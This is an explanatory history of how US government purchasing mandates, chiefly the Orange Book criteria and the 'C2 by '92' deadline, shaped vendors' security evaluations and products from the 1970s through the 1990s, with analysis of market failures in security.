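# Government purchasing mandates and the adoption of secure computer design, from "C2 by '92" to AI contract clauses

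## Why a government would use its purchases to improve security

A purchasing mandate is a rule that government bodies may buy or use only products that meet a stated requirement. The US government has made such rules for computer security since the 1980s. The earliest were based on the Orange Book, a 1983 Defense Department standard that graded computer systems by how much an agency could trust them with sensitive data. Later rules covered cryptography, various security products and cloud services. Since 2024, federal agencies have also had purchasing rules for artificial intelligence. Officials wanted safer computers in their own offices, and they hoped that vendors who built safer products for the government would then sell them to everyone else.

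The policy assumes that customers will not get secure products simply by shopping for them. Economists and vendors have given several reasons for this.

### What goes wrong in an ordinary market

The best-known explanation comes from the used-car market, whose problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, applied it to computer security. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000, even though people would have paid $3,000 for a good car if they could have recognised one.

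A computer system's security is hard to see. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that security engineers still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement: the system must prevent every unauthorized use, and proving that it does requires anticipating every possible threat. Flaws do not show up in daily work either, because ordinary users do not look for improper ways in. A carefully secured product can therefore look identical to a carelessly secured one in a demonstration, though it usually costs more to build.

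*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, objects that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas security vendors are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, whatever it had spent and however many incidents it had suffered. Those companies were buyers, so the survey is weak evidence about vendors, and the post acknowledges that it does not settle the matter. Still, if vendors do not know how secure their products are, making them disclose what they know will not help much, and an outside examiner would have to find out things that nobody knows yet.

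Even a well-informed buyer may spend too little on security, because part of the damage from a breach falls on other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might spend $100 on software to protect the machine, but not $1 to stop intruders from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* reports that in 2000 Camp and Wolfram compared an insecure computer to a coal fire, whose owner does not pay for the smoke. They proposed trading vulnerability credits, modeled on carbon credits.

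Cash machine fraud offers some evidence that companies take more care over security when they are liable for the losses. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Four countries make a small sample, but higher security spending cannot explain the lower fraud in America. Software vendors have mostly been in a similar position to the European banks, since their licences disclaim nearly all responsibility for damage.

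For *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1991 study *Computers at Risk*, a committee asked hardware and software companies why they did not offer more security. The vendors said that customers told them what protections they would like, but never that they would refuse to buy a product without them. The first company to release a secure product could charge extra for a year or two, after which customers expected the same protection as a standard feature. Some retailers avoided security products because the subject dampened enthusiasm. One vendor marketed essentially the same operating system in two ways, stressing functions to single users and security to offices with a network. The committee acknowledged that market data were poor, and it relied heavily on its members' own experience.

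The Unix operating system was at first more secure than most commercial systems. Academic programmers then added remote log-in and remote command execution, and commercial customers demanded these features even though they made the system harder to secure. Anderson considers such choices rational. A program is worth more to each user when many others use it, so a company that gains users early tends to keep them, which makes it profitable to ship first and fix problems later. A company that sells an operating system must also attract application developers, and strict security makes their work harder.

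Security officials still complain that the market does not reward secure products. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025), the security chief of the bank JPMorganChase, wrote that fierce competition had led software providers to put releasing features quickly ahead of security. Few private customers have more bargaining power than JPMorganChase, yet Opet still resorted to a public appeal. In a speech prepared in 2024, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly argued that companies know how to build secure technology but the market gives them no incentive to do it.

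### What government demand could change

Governments can also regulate a product directly, as they did with cars when they required restraints and emission controls that few buyers had asked for. Or they can make vendors liable for damage. A purchasing mandate is milder than either because it binds the government's own agencies, and any vendor can choose not to sell to them.

A government could change a vendor's calculations through its purchases. It can pay for expert examination that a single office could never afford and share the result among all its agencies, which makes it easier for them to tell secure products from insecure ones. It can also promise a large block of sales. The National Research Council's *The Need to Establish an Information Security Foundation* (1991), a chapter of *Computers at Risk*, concluded that vendors would respond to consistent and credible demand but could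 not be expected to lead. Software is expensive to write but nearly free to copy, so once a vendor has built a protection for the government, it may cost very little to include it in every copy.

The STU-III secure telephone shows what government demand can achieve under good conditions. The National Security Agency (NSA) brought vendors into the design, five competed, and three made products. The price of secure voice and data equipment fell from over $10,000 a unit to about $2,000, according to the National Academies. But the government had already paid for years of research, and the Defense Department bought telephones by the thousand. A mandate to buy only approved products leaves vendors with more of the risk if the government doesn't also fund research or buy in bulk.

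A purchasing mandate helps least with harm to third parties. It does not make a vendor pay for that harm, and third parties benefit only if buyers outside the government also adopt the safer product.

### The chain from policy to purchase

A mandate works through a series of decisions. Officials issue a policy requiring agencies to buy only products that meet a certain standard. Specialists write a technical criterion that sets out what a product must do. Evaluators, who may work for the government or for a licensed laboratory, examine products against the criterion, and those that pass go on an approved list. Contracting officers copy the requirement into their requests for proposals (the documents that invite bids) and into contracts. Finally, someone must reject products that fail or grant a waiver, which is official permission to buy them anyway.

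This approach can fail at any step. For example, a policy may cover too few buyers to interest vendors. In 1990, agencies that handled classified information and their suppliers were likely to ask for Orange Book ratings, but most of the market consisted of other buyers, who accepted less security.

A government may still be working on its security criteria when a product designed to meet them goes on sale. The database company Sybase began work in 1985 on a product meant to satisfy one of the higher Orange Book classes and released it in February 1990. The government was still reviewing its criteria for databases, so nobody could rate the product. The Air Force adopted it anyway, and the National Academies committee expected it to be in use for a full year before any evaluation results came out.

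Evaluation can be slow. Vendors took about three to six years to develop and release a product, and evaluators tended to start late in that cycle, so a rating often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. By 1990 the government was completing about five evaluations a year. These evaluators worked for the government, which would rely on their findings. Under the later Common Criteria scheme, vendors instead chose and paid a commercial laboratory, which Anderson thought gave them a motive to shop around for the easiest one.

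Agencies can also mistake a product's place on an approved list for permission to use it. The Department of Defense (1985) warned in the revised Orange Book that a product's rating did not authorize its use in any particular setting. An official still had to judge the whole installation, including its users, connections and data.

Security requirements are often weakened or lost in contracting. The National Computer Security Center, the NSA body that ran Orange Book evaluations, published a guideline on turning the criteria into language for requests for proposals, but practice varied. The National Academies committee collected 30 requests from 1989 and found that five contained no security requirements. Thirteen cited the government's security standards, but three of those, all from defense organizations, did not specify an Orange Book level. Only six required auditing. Vendors could also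 protest that a strict requirement limited competition, and the Air Force dropped one for personal computers because no conforming machines existed. Other agencies listed security as an option that carried no weight in the choice between bids, which vendors took as lip service.

A failure of enforcement does the most damage because it makes every other link ineffective. Even agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, useful and compatible with what they already owned. The committee found no sign that vendors without a rating lost sales, so vendors had little reason to pay for an evaluation. The problem also reinforces itself, because agencies need waivers to get their work done when the approved list is short, and each waiver weakens the case for getting another product onto the list.

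### What a buyer can check

All of this assumes that someone can specify what a secure product is. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no complete method for building a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience, which they described as warnings more than absolute rules. They wrote for designers and did not discuss how a buyer might check each principle, so the right-hand column below lists possible checks.

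| Principle | What it asks of the designer | How far a buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design as small and simple as possible | Property of the whole design |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | Feature: try an account with no permissions |
| Complete mediation | Check authority on every access to every object | Feature: withdraw a permission and repeat the request |
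| Open design | Rely on secret keys, never on a secret design | Partly: ask for the design and have experts read it |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys for a sensitive action | Feature: try the action with one key |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the rights the job needs | Property of the whole design |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that users share | Property of the whole design |
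| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough to use correctly by habit | Partly: watch people use it |

A buyer can see a system handle a thousand requests correctly and still not know whether some other path bypasses its security checks. The Department of Defense addressed this by writing two kinds of requirement into the Orange Book. Feature requirements cover the protections a system must have, such as individual log-in or an audit log of who did what. Assurance requirements call for evidence that those protections work as claimed, for instance that an intruder cannot erase entries from the audit log.

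Features are much easier to specify in a contract than assurance. A buyer can test whether two machines exchange data according to a standard, but to judge assurance an evaluator must understand how a system works inside and how somebody might attack it. A mandate is therefore likely to produce features more reliably than assurance. It may even make systems less simple, since every required feature adds code that could contain mistakes.

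Private customers do not make up for this. Smith (2012), reviewing the eight principles almost four decades later, found "no real market for simplicity", because companies depend on selling improvements and each improvement makes the system more complex. Some of the other principles fared better than others, but not because buyers could check them more easily. Least privilege is hard to check, yet it remains a staple of security practice. Complete mediation has faded as networks came to divide access decisions among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide alone.

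### Four tests of success

A mandate can do well at one stage and fail at the next, so it takes several questions to judge one:

1. Did compliant products appear?
2. Did agencies use them as the rule required?
3. Were those products harder to attack than others?
4. Did the benefit reach customers outside the government?

A long list of approved products shows only that vendors supplied them. Purchase records can show whether agencies complied, but the products they bought may have their protections switched off. Resistance to attack is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing evaluated products with similar unevaluated ones, and counting certificates can't replace that comparison. The benefit to other customers depends on whether the vendor put the protection into its ordinary product or into a special government edition.

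It is also unclear what vendors would have done without government policy. Most commercial systems had no security features in 1980. By 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files, and many people in the field credited government policy. The timing is consistent with that view, but also with other explanations. Before any mandate took effect, companies were already selling add-on programs for IBM mainframes that identified users, controlled access and kept audit trails, because more people were sharing each machine. But the market analyst Datapro reported that most sales of such programs were to organizations that federal or state regulations required to have security controls.

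Lipner reviewed the Orange Book for the computer maker Digital Equipment before it came out. Three decades later, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), he still could not say whether vendors would have added its basic features without the government's program. The strongest evidence that the mandate had an effect is the protections that vendors built for the government and that private customers would not pay for. Those products probably exist because of the mandate, but products that only the government wants do little for anyone else.

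## Grading commercial systems: the Orange Book, 1979 to 1987

Until the late 1960s, defense agencies protected classified data by running batches of jobs on computers in locked vaults. Newer machines served many people at once from terminals, including some who weren't cleared to see all the data on the machine. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo but sometimes had to classify a mission, wanted cleared and uncleared staff to share the same mainframes. A Defense Science Board task force concluded that no existing technology could do this safely.

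### From building to grading

The Air Force first tried to have such a system built. In 1972 a panel of experts proposed that one part of the operating system, called a reference monitor, should check every attempt to use data. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse completely. The Air Force, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA and the computer maker Honeywell began rebuilding the Multics operating system on this plan, but the funding collapsed in 1976. Some senior Air Force officials had never supported the project, believing that industry would solve any problem worth solving. ARPA helped pay for at least four other secure systems in the late 1970s, but research contractors did the work and nobody had a clear plan for getting the results into commercial products.

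Steve Walker, who had managed security research at ARPA, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and led a change of strategy. The department would publish criteria, companies would build products to meet them, and government staff would grade the results. Lipner could not establish exactly what prompted the change. Schaefer became the National Computer Security Center's chief scientist in 1982, and his memoir, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, gives a practical reason: systems built specially for the government became fragile and costly once manufacturers dropped the hardware and the developers moved on. A product also sold to other customers would last longer.

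Vendors disliked grading less than building to a government specification because it let them design their own products, though ratings would still affect what they could sell to the government. They also had a say in the criteria. From 1979 the department held public seminars and private technical meetings with many of the major manufacturers, and several of their engineers later reviewed drafts.

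### Writing the scale

Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a non-profit research organization that advised the Air Force, made the first full proposal in October 1979. It had seven levels, and a product needed mandatory access control (rules, based on labels and clearances, that users cannot override) to rank above the lowest evaluated level. Hardly any commercial products had this, so the Center's first public draft, in May 1982, added two classes, C1 and C2, for products without it.

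The drafters disagreed about whether to have a single scale. Another MITRE report proposed a menu from which each developer would pick the requirements that suited a product's intended use. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, had spent years in defense procurement. He argued that purchasing officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs, so they needed a short, ordered list of grades. Schell won, and the Center modeled the labels on bond ratings so that nobody could later add a weaker class below the entry level of a division.

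The drawback of a single scale is that a product must meet every requirement of a class to earn it. The drafters had named KVM, a secure version of an IBM operating system, as a model for the top class. According to Schaefer, it would have received the lowest rating, because its trusted core could not identify which individual was using a file inside each virtual machine. Schaefer still thought the ordered scale was right, but regretted that the drafters never wrote down which requirements mattered most.

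The Center published the Orange Book in August 1983, and the Defense Department made it an official standard in December 1985.

### What each class required

The criteria apply mainly to the trusted computing base, the Department of Defense's term for all the hardware and software that enforces a system's security rules. Each class keeps the requirements of the one below and adds to them.

| Class | Main protections added | Main evidence and structure added |
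|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail evaluation | None |
| C1 | Log-in; users control who shares their files | Self-protection against tampering; tests for obvious ways around the controls |
| C2 | Individual accountability; audit log; clearing of reused storage | Search for obvious flaws exposing protected resources or the audit log |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | Expert analysis of design and code; a model of the security rules |
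| B2 | Mandatory control over all accessible resources; a trusted log-in path | Modular design; least privilege; a formal model; search for hidden channels |
| B3 | Lists of users barred from a file; security alarms; safe recovery after a crash | A simple central mechanism; removal of code not needed for security |
| A1 | None | Formal specification and verification of the design; secure delivery |

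In division C, the owner of a file decides who may read it. In division B, the system also compares labels. A program running for a user at the Secret level can read Secret and Confidential files but not Top Secret ones, and it can write only to files labeled Secret or higher. The rule on writing guards against Trojan horses, which are useful programs with hidden hostile code. Without it, such a program could read a Secret file on behalf of a cleared user and copy the contents into a Confidential file for someone else to collect.

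C2 differs from C1 mostly in features. It adds sections on auditing and on clearing reused storage, and it requires access controls that can admit or exclude a single user. It adds only one sentence on the system's internal architecture, requiring the system to isolate protected resources so that access control and auditing apply to them. The requirement for design documents is unchanged. A vendor could therefore keep a sprawling operating system and qualify by adding the missing features.

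B1 is a partial exception to the pattern, since it already requires that experts study the source code and that the vendor fix or neutralize every flaw they find. But Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles enter the standard at B2, where the trusted computing base must consist of largely independent modules, each with only the privileges it needs. At B3 the base must use a "conceptually simple" protection mechanism, and its designers must work to minimize complexity and leave out everything not critical to protection.

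The drafters chose the word "simple" carefully. The 1972 panel had required the mechanism to be small, but a small program can still be hard to understand. Schaefer recalls that some companies had limited the length of each module, so programmers cut long modules off partway and continued them in new ones, which made the code harder to understand.

The standard also explains why an existing system with added security belongs in the lower classes. The trusted computing base of such a system covers much of the operating system, which is too much code to analyse. Evaluators therefore have to rely on tests, which cannot rule out a later attack. Chokhani (1992), an account of the program in *Communications of the ACM*, likewise gave B1 as the highest class that retrofitted systems could reach. From B2 upward, a vendor had to design for security from the start.

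B2 systems also had to deal with covert channels, which pass information through parts of the system not intended for communication. For example, a Secret program might be unable to read a Top Secret file but still able to detect whether it exists. A hostile Top Secret program could then send it a message one bit at a time by creating and deleting files. The standard treated rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals ran at about that speed, and rates below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It did not require vendors to close every channel, since closing them all could slow the system for legitimate users.

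The testing guidelines indicate how much assurance a C2 rating carried. At least two people with bachelor's degrees in computer science would rerun the vendor's tests and devise at least five attacks of their own. Testing would take one to three months, but the team needed to spend only 20 hours on the machine. For A1, a team of at least three would devise 25 attacks over three to six months, and each person would spend at least 50 hours on the machine.

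### How a product earned a rating

A vendor started by sending a proposal to the National Computer Security Center. *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), the Center's guide for vendors, required the proposal to include a company profile, a technical description and market information, including which government requirements the product would satisfy. Vendors paid to design and develop their products, and the government paid for evaluation, so the Center could not use a fee to limit demand. It chose products partly by their usefulness to the government and partly by whether it had evaluators available.

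Evaluation had five phases, with team sizes as Chokhani gives them:

1. In the preliminary technical review, two or three evaluators visited the vendor and judged whether the planned architecture could reach the target class.
2. During vendor assistance, while the company designed and built the product, three to five evaluators advised on how design choices might affect the rating.
3. For design analysis, the team grew to between five and eight. The vendor trained them in how the product worked inside, and they wrote an assessment against each requirement. A board of senior experts questioned them on it, partly to keep ratings consistent.
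4. In formal evaluation, the team tested the finished product. The Center then published a report and added the product to its Evaluated Products List. Evaluators told the vendor about vulnerabilities as they found them, so that the company could fix them first, and kept the details from the public.
5. Rating maintenance extended the rating to new versions. Vendor employees whom the Center had trained reviewed each change and certified that it did not weaken security.

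The Center added the last phase, rating maintenance, because slow evaluations left ratings out of date. A rating covered only the exact hardware and software on the list, and the vendor was often several releases ahead by the time the rating arrived. Rating maintenance at first covered only classes C1 to B1, so the products with the most assurance were the hardest to keep current. Schaefer reports that the Center's staff could not agree on how to apply rating maintenance at B2 or above.

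Evaluation was free but could still be expensive for vendors, which had to write documents, train evaluators and keep a development team together while they waited. Schaefer recalls vendors abandoning products because the hardware had become obsolete before the evaluation ended.

### Early disputes

Vendors who had helped with the drafts thought they knew what ratings to expect. The 1982 draft named real systems as examples of each class, including RACF, IBM's add-on security program for mainframes, as an example of C2. The Center dropped the examples before publication. In 1984, it rated RACF C1, and at about the same time it gave the competing program ACF2 a C2 rating.

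Lipner and Schaefer both attribute the result to concerns about performance, but they disagree about which requirement RACF failed to meet. Lipner, who found no document giving the reasons, recalls that RACF did not ensure that a new file was free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that clearing the storage would slow the machine too much, although ACF2 did it. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, attributes the result to auditing, which IBM's customers wanted to be able to turn off to improve performance. The standard's text fits Lipner's account better, because C2 has an absolute rule against leftover data but requires only that a system be able to record events, and it lets administrators choose which users to audit.

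The rule on leftover data was clear, but other requirements used terms that the drafters had picked up over years of working together. For example, a C2 system had to control access to "named objects (e.g., files and programs)". Vendors and evaluators argued over whether this included the channels that running programs use to exchange messages. If it did, the vendor had to add access controls and auditing to every such channel. They also argued over how far log-in and auditing should apply to operators in the machine room, who could physically reach the computer and its storage media anyway.

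The drafters could not settle such questions, because when evaluators consulted them individually, they often disagreed about what they had meant. The Center therefore began issuing formal interpretations and treating them like judicial precedents. Each took weeks to years, so a vendor might have to choose an architecture before getting an answer. According to Schaefer, interpretations always seemed to add requirements, a tendency that people in the program called criteria creep. In 1985 the Center opened an online forum for discussing the criteria. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

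Documentation caused similar trouble. For C2, the Orange Book required only a description of the manufacturer's "philosophy of protection" and of the interfaces between any separate modules. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding much more, because they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write design documents for the evaluators, and the engineers building the product did not use them. The evaluators had some basis for their demand, because an appendix to the standard lists complete design documentation among the things a vendor must supply. The Center's guide described this documentation as what a new developer would need to support the system. The paperwork helped evaluators understand a product but probably did little to improve its design.

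Inexperience made these disputes worse. Few people in the country had built a secure system, and many of those preferred building another to inspecting somebody else's. The Center and its contractors hired recent graduates, and vendors complained that they knew less than the developers they were judging. Unusual designs were a particular problem. One former vendor employee told Lipner about a computer that did only administrative work and ran no untrusted programs. The evaluators still insisted on internal barriers to protect it from such programs. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticized evaluation more generally for not rewarding vendors for security that exceeded the stated requirements or met them differently.

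### The expected climb

The Center's planners expected vendors to start by getting their existing products rated C2, then add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that could safely hold data at several levels of classification. Staff described B1 as mandatory access control with "training wheels". They tried to set each division's entry requirements so that a good product from the top of the division below could evolve to meet them.

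This made sense for the step from C2 to B1, which a vendor could take by adding features, but the step from B1 to B2 usually meant restructuring the operating system. A company that had reached B1 the cheapest way, by attaching labels to an old design, had done little of that work. The standard warned that moving between classes would take considerable investment, so the plan depended on customers who would pay for it.

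The planners believed those customers would come, including from private business. They expected labels to become so common that they wanted B1 to enforce the same rule on writing as the higher classes, so that application developers would not have to program for two kinds of system. There was already some reason for doubt. In the late 1960s, Pentagon staff had used ADEPT-50, an experimental system that gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session and restricted it to people who had access to all those other files. Users soon found that colleagues could not open their work. The comparison is imperfect because the Orange Book's rules were different, but both systems could block file sharing that users considered reasonable. Businesses also had different priorities. Banks, for instance, worried far more about someone altering a transaction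 than about someone reading it, while mandatory access control in the Orange Book was mainly a defense against disclosure.

Government buyers did not behave as planned either. When Multics became the first product rated B2, the Air Force tried to require B2 or an equivalent in a purchase. A procurement officer refused because only one product could comply, which would prevent competition. Schell had designed the ordered scale for procurement officers, but it did not help when only one product had the required rating. Other buyers asked for too much. Many contracts specified A1 for systems whose users were all cleared for nearly everything on the machine, though Schaefer thought B1 would have been enough. One contract required A2, a class that the drafters had removed because nobody could yet build such a system. Schaefer could not persuade the Center's own director or most of its office heads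 to use products from the Evaluated Products List.

The 1985 standard required Defense Department bodies to use the criteria when evaluating systems for sensitive data, but it did not set a minimum class for them to buy. In July 1987 a national policy set C2 as the minimum for agencies handling national security information. The planners had expected vendors to start at C2 and move on to higher classes.

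## The "C2 by '92" deadline and its results, 1987 to 1999

By the end of 1987 the National Computer Security Center had completed only ten evaluations. To speed things up, the government had just set a 1992 deadline for agencies to have C2 protection on their shared computers. The Center promoted the goal with the slogan "C2 by '92". According to Lipner, the Center hoped that government demand for C2 systems would lead vendors to fill the Evaluated Products List.

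### What the rules required

The deadline came from the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, an interagency committee that set security policy for government communications and computers. The policy applied to executive branch agencies and their contractors. It gave them five years, until July 1992, to provide the C2 level of protection on any computer shared by users who were not all authorized to see all the classified or sensitive unclassified information on it. This scope was broader than Lipner's description of the policy as a rule for agencies that processed national security information, since sensitive unclassified information also includes things like personal records.

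The policy set a requirement for systems in use and did not mention evaluation or the Evaluated Products List, so an agency could try to meet it with an unevaluated product. Strictly speaking, "C2 by '92" was not a purchasing mandate, although the Center hoped it would work like one.

An agency's own approving official could also grant an exception if stronger security would cost too much, be technically unsound or hold up operations. The official had to put the reasons in writing and list alternative measures, and the head of the agency had to make steady progress toward removing the need for the exception. The policy did not require anyone outside the agency to approve or count exceptions.

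The Department of Defense put the deadline into its rules in March 1988 with *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)*, usually cited as Directive 5200.28. Under the directive, officials determined which Orange Book class a system needed by comparing the clearance of its least-cleared user with the sensitivity of its most sensitive data. A wider gap called for a higher class. Any system that needed at least C2 had to "implement required security features by 1992".

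This requirement was weaker than a duty to buy evaluated products. The directive defined security features as functions and mechanisms, such as log-in and audit trails, and defined assurance separately as confidence that they work. Officials could therefore read the deadline as a demand for features alone. For systems that needed more than C2, the directive explicitly allowed products not on the Evaluated Products List if their features matched the required level. Officials did have to state the necessary Orange Book level in purchase specifications, but a vendor could answer a request for C2 with an unevaluated product and a claim that it had the right features.

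The deadline did not apply to many computers. The Department of Defense normally exempted systems whose users were all entitled to see everything on them, along with computers embedded in larger equipment. It also exempted personal computers whose hardware could not support internal security controls, if every user was entitled to all the data on them. These exemptions were reasonable, because C2 protects users of a shared machine from one another. They also meant that the deadline did little about desktop computers, which were then spreading through government offices.

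Even a system covered by the deadline could miss it. If adding the features would be too expensive, slow or disruptive, officials could substitute physical or administrative safeguards, such as a guarded room. The head of a military service or defense agency, or a senior official appointed by that head, could also authorize an exception. Officials had to review each exception whenever they reapproved the system, at least every three years, but the directive set no limit on how often they could renew it.

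### The interim route

Some defense programs could find no suitable C2 product, and others could not afford to move their software onto one. The Center published a guide for them, Baker's *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, which described how a program's own technical analysts could check an unrated system against the C2 requirements. The analysts would first examine the system's architecture, especially whether its security functions were isolated from ordinary programs, then the C2 features, and then the documentation and tests. They would give their findings to the official who decided whether the system could handle sensitive data.

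The guide gave programs a more careful alternative to accepting a vendor's word, but it could not fully replace an evaluation. In the Center's evaluations, the vendor signed an agreement to open its confidential design documents, while analysts for a single program would usually have had less leverage over the vendor. Their conclusion also applied to only one system in one setting, so another agency with the same product had to repeat much of the work. Each such approval also reduced the vendor's incentive to seek a rating.

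Baker presented the route as temporary and expected the list of rated products to keep growing. The guide did not cover connections to local or wide-area networks, which were increasingly common.

### Civilian agencies

The 1987 policy also claimed authority over sensitive unclassified information in civilian agencies. However, the Computer Security Act of 1987, which became law in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards on most unclassified federal computers. The bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year.

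The Act required agencies to write a security plan for each sensitive system and to train their staff. Its definition of sensitive information included any unclassified information whose loss or misuse could harm the national interest, federal programs or personal privacy, according to *Computer Security* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. In July 1988 the White House budget office told agencies to list their security controls in the plans, report each one as either planned or implemented, and send the plans to NIST and the NSA. An agency could therefore complete its paperwork while important protections were still only planned.

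That seems to have happened often. *Federal Computer Security Market, 1992-1997* (1992), which the market research firm INPUT published three months before the C2 deadline, concluded that for many agencies the planning had become a "mere paperwork exercise". Most plans left out network security, and agencies had failed to involve the people who used the systems. Tight budgets were the main limit on spending, and many agencies put their money into projects with more visible benefits.

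INPUT expected federal spending on computer security to grow by about 5% a year, from $609 million in 1992 to $761 million in 1997. Its summary of the forces driving the market put the Computer Security Act first and did not list the C2 deadline. The study is a limited test of the deadline's influence because it excluded classified systems, where the C2 rule had the most force, and because INPUT had done no new survey of agencies or vendors since 1990. But it gives little sign that civilian offices were rushing to buy C2 products.

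C2 ended up as advice for these agencies. NIST and NSA's *Guidance on the Selection of Low Level Assurance Evaluated Products* (1999), a bulletin drafted while the Common Criteria were in preparation, recommended C2 as a minimum for general use where threats were low. If no rated American product was suitable, agencies could use Canadian or European ones with a similar rating or, failing that, products still awaiting evaluation. The bulletin warned that a product awaiting evaluation might fail, or that the vendor might have replaced it with a newer version by the time it passed.

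### More products, mostly after the deadline

The Evaluated Products List did grow. Lipner counted 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, of which 56 came after 1990.

| Class | 1984 to 1990 | 1991 to 1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

The number of distinct products was smaller than the number of evaluations because some vendors had several versions of the same system evaluated. The total also includes a few databases and network components.

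Most of the growth in evaluations came too late for the deadline. By the end of 1992 the Center had completed 30 evaluations across all classes. It completed 17 in 1994, the busiest year, and 11 in 1995. An agency that tried to comply on time had few products to choose from, and some of those were old versions.

The policy may still have influenced vendors despite the delay. Products took so long to develop and evaluate that work begun in 1988 could easily have earned a rating in 1994. The surge might also have come from growth in the computer industry or from vendors copying their competitors, and the counts cannot separate these causes. Lipner concludes from the counts that "C2 by '92" appears to have worked, at least in getting vendors to submit products.

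Lipner also thinks that buyers complied with little effort. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so government customers eventually could hardly buy an unevaluated commercial operating system. Agencies did not have to choose between security and the product they wanted. This is a good way for a mandate to work because it depends very little on contracting officers and spreads the required features to private customers, who buy the same software.

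Agencies kept their own records of exceptions, and there appears to be no published count of those exceptions or of the working systems that met the standard by 1992. Buying a rated operating system did not guarantee compliance, since an administrator could leave auditing off or give everyone access to everything.

GAO (1999) reported that its auditors had found pervasive vulnerabilities in Defense Department systems in 1996, a few years after the C2 deadline, through detailed tests of the systems' general controls. Outsiders had broken in, installed hidden entry points and crashed whole networks. Authorized users could exploit the same weaknesses to commit fraud, a kind of misuse that C2's individual log-ins, access controls and audit logs were meant to deter. The auditors did not measure compliance with C2, so the vulnerable systems may have lacked these features, or had them but been badly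 managed.

### What the rating of Windows NT covered

Microsoft's Windows NT was an operating system for business computers, with individual log-ins and access controls on files. The Center gave version 3.5 a C2 rating in July 1995, three years after the deadline. By then Microsoft was selling version 3.51. The rating covered NT as a stand-alone machine and excluded networking, even though Microsoft sold one edition as a network server. Microsoft first obtained a C2 rating for a networked version of NT in late 1999, with version 4.0.

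The exclusion followed from how the Center had designed its criteria. Schaefer notes that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for stand-alone computers. The Center later published a volume that interpreted them for networks, but Schaefer and several colleagues opposed it because they thought too little was known about building secure networks. An evaluator who left the network out could at least give a definite answer about the rest of the system.

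The rating meant that evaluators had checked the log-in, file permissions and audit log on an unconnected computer. An agency that connected the machine to its office network was running a system they had not evaluated. Under Directive 5200.28, officials still had to examine each network and judge whether the connected system was safe. A hurried buyer could easily miss this because NT was still listed as a C2 product.

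Even within the configuration they examined, C2 evaluators ran only functional tests, according to NIST and NSA. These tests check that a feature does what its maker claims. Evaluators did not deliberately search for errors, although the vendor had to fix any they happened to find. This seems to fall short of the Orange Book's own testing guidelines, which called for a C2 team to devise at least five attacks. The roughly equivalent European rating required evaluators to try to break in and to run tests designed to find errors.

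A C2 rating did not prevent security flaws. Schaefer later complained that NT needed regular security patches because of hostile software on the Internet. C2 was never meant to withstand such attacks. Under C2, a hostile program that someone runs by accident can use all of that person's permissions.

Schaefer writes that the Center's leaders would not use some rated products, including NT and Dockmaster, the B2 Multics system that the Center ran for its evaluators and vendors.

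### Why the higher classes did not sell

The Center's planners had meant C2 to be a first step. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had ratings of B2 or above, and Honeywell had developed SCOMP with government money.

Two of the largest computer makers tried to enter this market and gave up. Digital Equipment built a secure virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart, but cancelled its evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. IBM developed Secure Xenix, a B2 version of the Unix-like system Xenix for personal computers, in the mid-1980s, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems rather than continue to market it. That firm, owned by Steve Walker, who had started the Defense Department's evaluation program, took Secure Xenix through two B2 evaluations. Lipner found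 that no vendor began a new system for B2 or above after the emphasis moved to C2. Most evaluations in the higher classes in the 1990s were therefore of existing products or work that vendors had already begun.

High assurance was expensive. Formal assurance work added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software for the Standard Mail Guard, which its developers designed to meet A1. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, describes an A1 project whose team finished its proofs, passed its tests and shipped the product, but never completed the full evaluation. The software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version. Vendors could not spread such costs over many sales, because only a small community needed computers that could handle several levels of classified data at once. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) gives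 high costs and the small number of users as the reasons these capabilities stayed out of commercial products.

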